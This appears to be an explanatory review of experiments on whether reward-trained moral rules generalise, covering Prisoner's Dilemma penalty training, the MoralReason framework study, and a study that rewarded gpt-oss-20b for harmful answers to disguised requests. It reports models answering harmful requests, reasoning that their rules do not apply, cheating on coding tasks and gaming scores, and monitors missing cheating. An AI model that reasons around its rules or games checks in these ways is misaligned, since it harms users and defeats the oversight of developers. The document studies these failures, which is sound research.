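In the games from the same test, the models that had learned selfish play before training on the penalty behaved much like the models trained on the penalty from the start. On the prompt without payoffs, the first group tended to copy defection, while the second tended to copy cooperation. Two models can therefore follow a rule about equally well and still behave differently in situations it doesn't cover.

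### A moral framework tested on unseen dilemmas

*MoralReason* (Zhiyu An and Wan Du) tests more directly whether a model can extend a hand-written reward to new cases. It uses 680 dilemmas from an existing dataset, all ones on which human annotators had disagreed. Each dilemma has two options. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 labeled which option fits each of three moral frameworks: utilitarianism (seek the best outcome), deontology (follow duties and prohibitions), and virtue ethics (do what a good person would do).

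An and Du then used GRPO to train three copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, one for each framework. A copy received +3 for choosing the option that matched its framework, −1 for choosing the other, and −3 for an unclear answer. It also received 0.3 points for each word associated with the framework, up to 2 points. They trained on 119 dilemmas where the frameworks disagreed and tested on 50 others. The test prompts didn't mention any framework.

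The scores for the three frameworks always add up to 1:

| Model | Utilitarian | Deontological | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained on utilitarian labels | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained on deontological labels | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

The gains on the target frameworks were 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology. Training on virtue ethics lowered the virtue score, so the model scored best on that framework before training.

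These numbers are not percentages of decisions. An and Du first measured how often a model chose each framework's option, then converted the three rates into scores with a formula that exaggerates the differences:

score of a framework = e^(its rate/τ) / (sum of e^(rate/τ) over all three frameworks)

The smaller τ is, the greater the exaggeration. If τ were 0.1, scores of 0.964 and 0.014 would mean the model chose the utilitarian option 42 percentage points more often than the deontological one. The reported scores are also the best that each copy reached on the test dilemmas at any point in training, which favours scores that are high by chance. The deontological copy peaked halfway through its 150 training steps and then got worse.

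A simpler habit, choosing the second option, could explain part of the utilitarian result. Claude's utilitarian label fell on the second option in 41.3% of dilemmas, and its deontological label did so in 25.1%. The whole difference must come from the 171 of 680 dilemmas on which the two frameworks disagree. If the same percentages hold across the full set, a model that always chose the second option would match the utilitarian label about 64 percentage points more often than the deontological label on those 171 dilemmas. Swapping the order of the options would show whether the model had learned this habit. The deontological result is harder to explain this way, because a model that always chose the first option would agree with virtue ethics much more than with utilitarianism, while the deontological copy agreed more with utilitarianism.

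The experiment is reasonable evidence that fixed rewards can shift a model's choices on dilemmas it hasn't seen, at least within one dataset and one format. It is weaker evidence of alignment with people. In one dilemma, a soldier faces a wounded enemy who can't fight now but soon will. The action labelled utilitarian is to kill him, which the laws of war forbid. A model that learned this framework perfectly would follow a language model's interpretation of a recognised moral theory, and would still choose a killing that many people consider murder.

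### Training that rewards breaking the rules

Researchers can also test how firmly a model holds a value by rewarding it for acting against that value. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, did this with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They first gave it "character training" on a constitution, a document with five rules for the model: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. They trained the model on documents about the rules and on example answers, and then used reinforcement learning in which a second model judged whether its answers followed the rules.

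The training worked on the preferences that were easiest to measure. The trained models almost always picked the listed cheeses and American companies, which the original model rarely did. Compared with the original, they gamed the scoring less often in short written tasks, but about as often in one set of software tasks. In a test of harmful behaviour by AI agents, two of the three trained versions behaved somewhat worse than the original.

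Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, while penalising harmful answers to requests in their ordinary wording. The original model's rate of harmful answers to new rewritten requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then but caught up by step 120. Harmful answers to requests in ordinary wording barely increased.

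A developer who checked only the ordinary requests would therefore have found models that obeyed the penalty almost perfectly. The experiment shows that a model can obey a penalty under the exact condition that triggers it and still do the same harm in another form. It can't show that a penalty by itself leaves such a gap, because the researchers deliberately rewarded harm where the penalty didn't apply.

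Further results suggest that the rule against harm did little to hold the models back. A model whose constitution lacked that rule was slowed about as much as the others. Continuing to reward the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the change further, but the rate still reached 65%. Separate training on coding tasks that allowed cheating included questions about the constitution, some of them about not gaming a metric. The models cheated just as much, so rewarding a rule in conversation had not taught them to follow it while programming.

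The models' written reasoning also changed. The character-trained models wrote before 92% of their harmful answers that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a weapon was small. The original model did so before 34%. Khursheed and colleagues conclude that the models retained the rules but reasoned their way around them. Part of the difference may come from habit, since the example answers in character training had taught the models to consider the constitution before answering. If a model always discusses its rules and training rewards the harmful answer, the model has to conclude that the rules don't apply.

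The researchers also varied the reasons given for the rules. They used one constitution with no reasons, one in which the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them, and one that derived the other rules from American interests. The choice made little difference, although two earlier studies they cite found that explaining rules helps. The third constitution may be a poor test of moral explanation, because its reason for avoiding harm was that the world would then trust American AI, and it included little about the people harmed.

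Some of the character training did last. After learning to cheat on code, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on the short written tasks. After the training on harmful requests, lying rose in the original model but barely increased in the character-trained ones. Khursheed and colleagues cite equally mixed results from other recent work. Training against scheming weakened only slightly under further training on other abilities, but a small amount of conflicting data erased the effects of another method. They suggest that character training may last when later training doesn't reward the opposite behaviour.

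The study used one fairly small model, with one round of character training for each constitution, and its rewards for harmful answers were intentionally artificial. It still gives good reason to doubt that following rules in training amounts to holding a value firmly, but it can't show how large the problem is in the most capable models.

### Tests that go beyond the rule

The most obvious test is to try the model in new situations, but these must differ from training in a way that separates the possible explanations. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, giving cooperation the higher number would help distinguish a model that understands cooperation from one that picks the lower-numbered move, while only renaming the moves would not. A stronger test would use cases in which the rule and its purpose diverge. For example, if the opponent defects by accident and apologises, the written rule permits retaliation,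 but someone who cared about fair dealing would probably not retaliate.

A second kind of test looks for harms that the reward leaves out. Tennant and colleagues recommend measuring things that the reward doesn't directly encode, and suggest the players' total points, the equality of their points and the lowest score. Applied to single rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, these give:

| Round | Written penalty | Total points | Equality | Lowest score |
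|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Both defect, after the opponent defected last time | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the model defects, after the opponent defected last time | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the model defects, after the opponent cooperated last time | −3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rounds leave the opponent equally badly off, but only one carries a penalty. In the third, the opponent returns to cooperating and gets nothing. This must have happened often in the tests against a random opponent, because the penalty-trained model mostly defected after a defection, and the opponent then cooperated about half the time. The model still scored almost perfectly on its own moral measure.

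The third test is human judgement that played no part in training. People who neither wrote the rule nor labelled the training data would judge records of the model's behaviour without knowing which model produced them. They should include people in the position of those the behaviour affects, and the records should include cases the rule doesn't cover. The same test suits a model trained with RLHF, as long as the judges and cases are new. Where people disagree, as they did over all the dilemmas in *MoralReason*, the split should be reported instead of treating the majority view as correct.

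Small tests give imprecise estimates. If judges approved of a model's choice in 40 of 50 dilemmas, the true approval rate could plausibly be from about 69% to 91%. In the Prisoner's Dilemma study, each type of model made 250 moves per test game, about half of them after the opponent had cooperated. Even if a model had never betrayed a cooperating opponent in those roughly 125 moves, its true betrayal rate could be as high as about 2.4%.

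Failing any of these tests is strong evidence that a model has learned something narrower than the value behind the rule. Passing them all would support calling the model aligned in the laboratory sense, but would be weaker evidence of intent alignment, which depends on what the model is trying to do. Reading the model's reasoning can help reveal its aims, but Khursheed and colleagues found that automated monitors missed more of the cheating by the character-trained models in some coding tasks.
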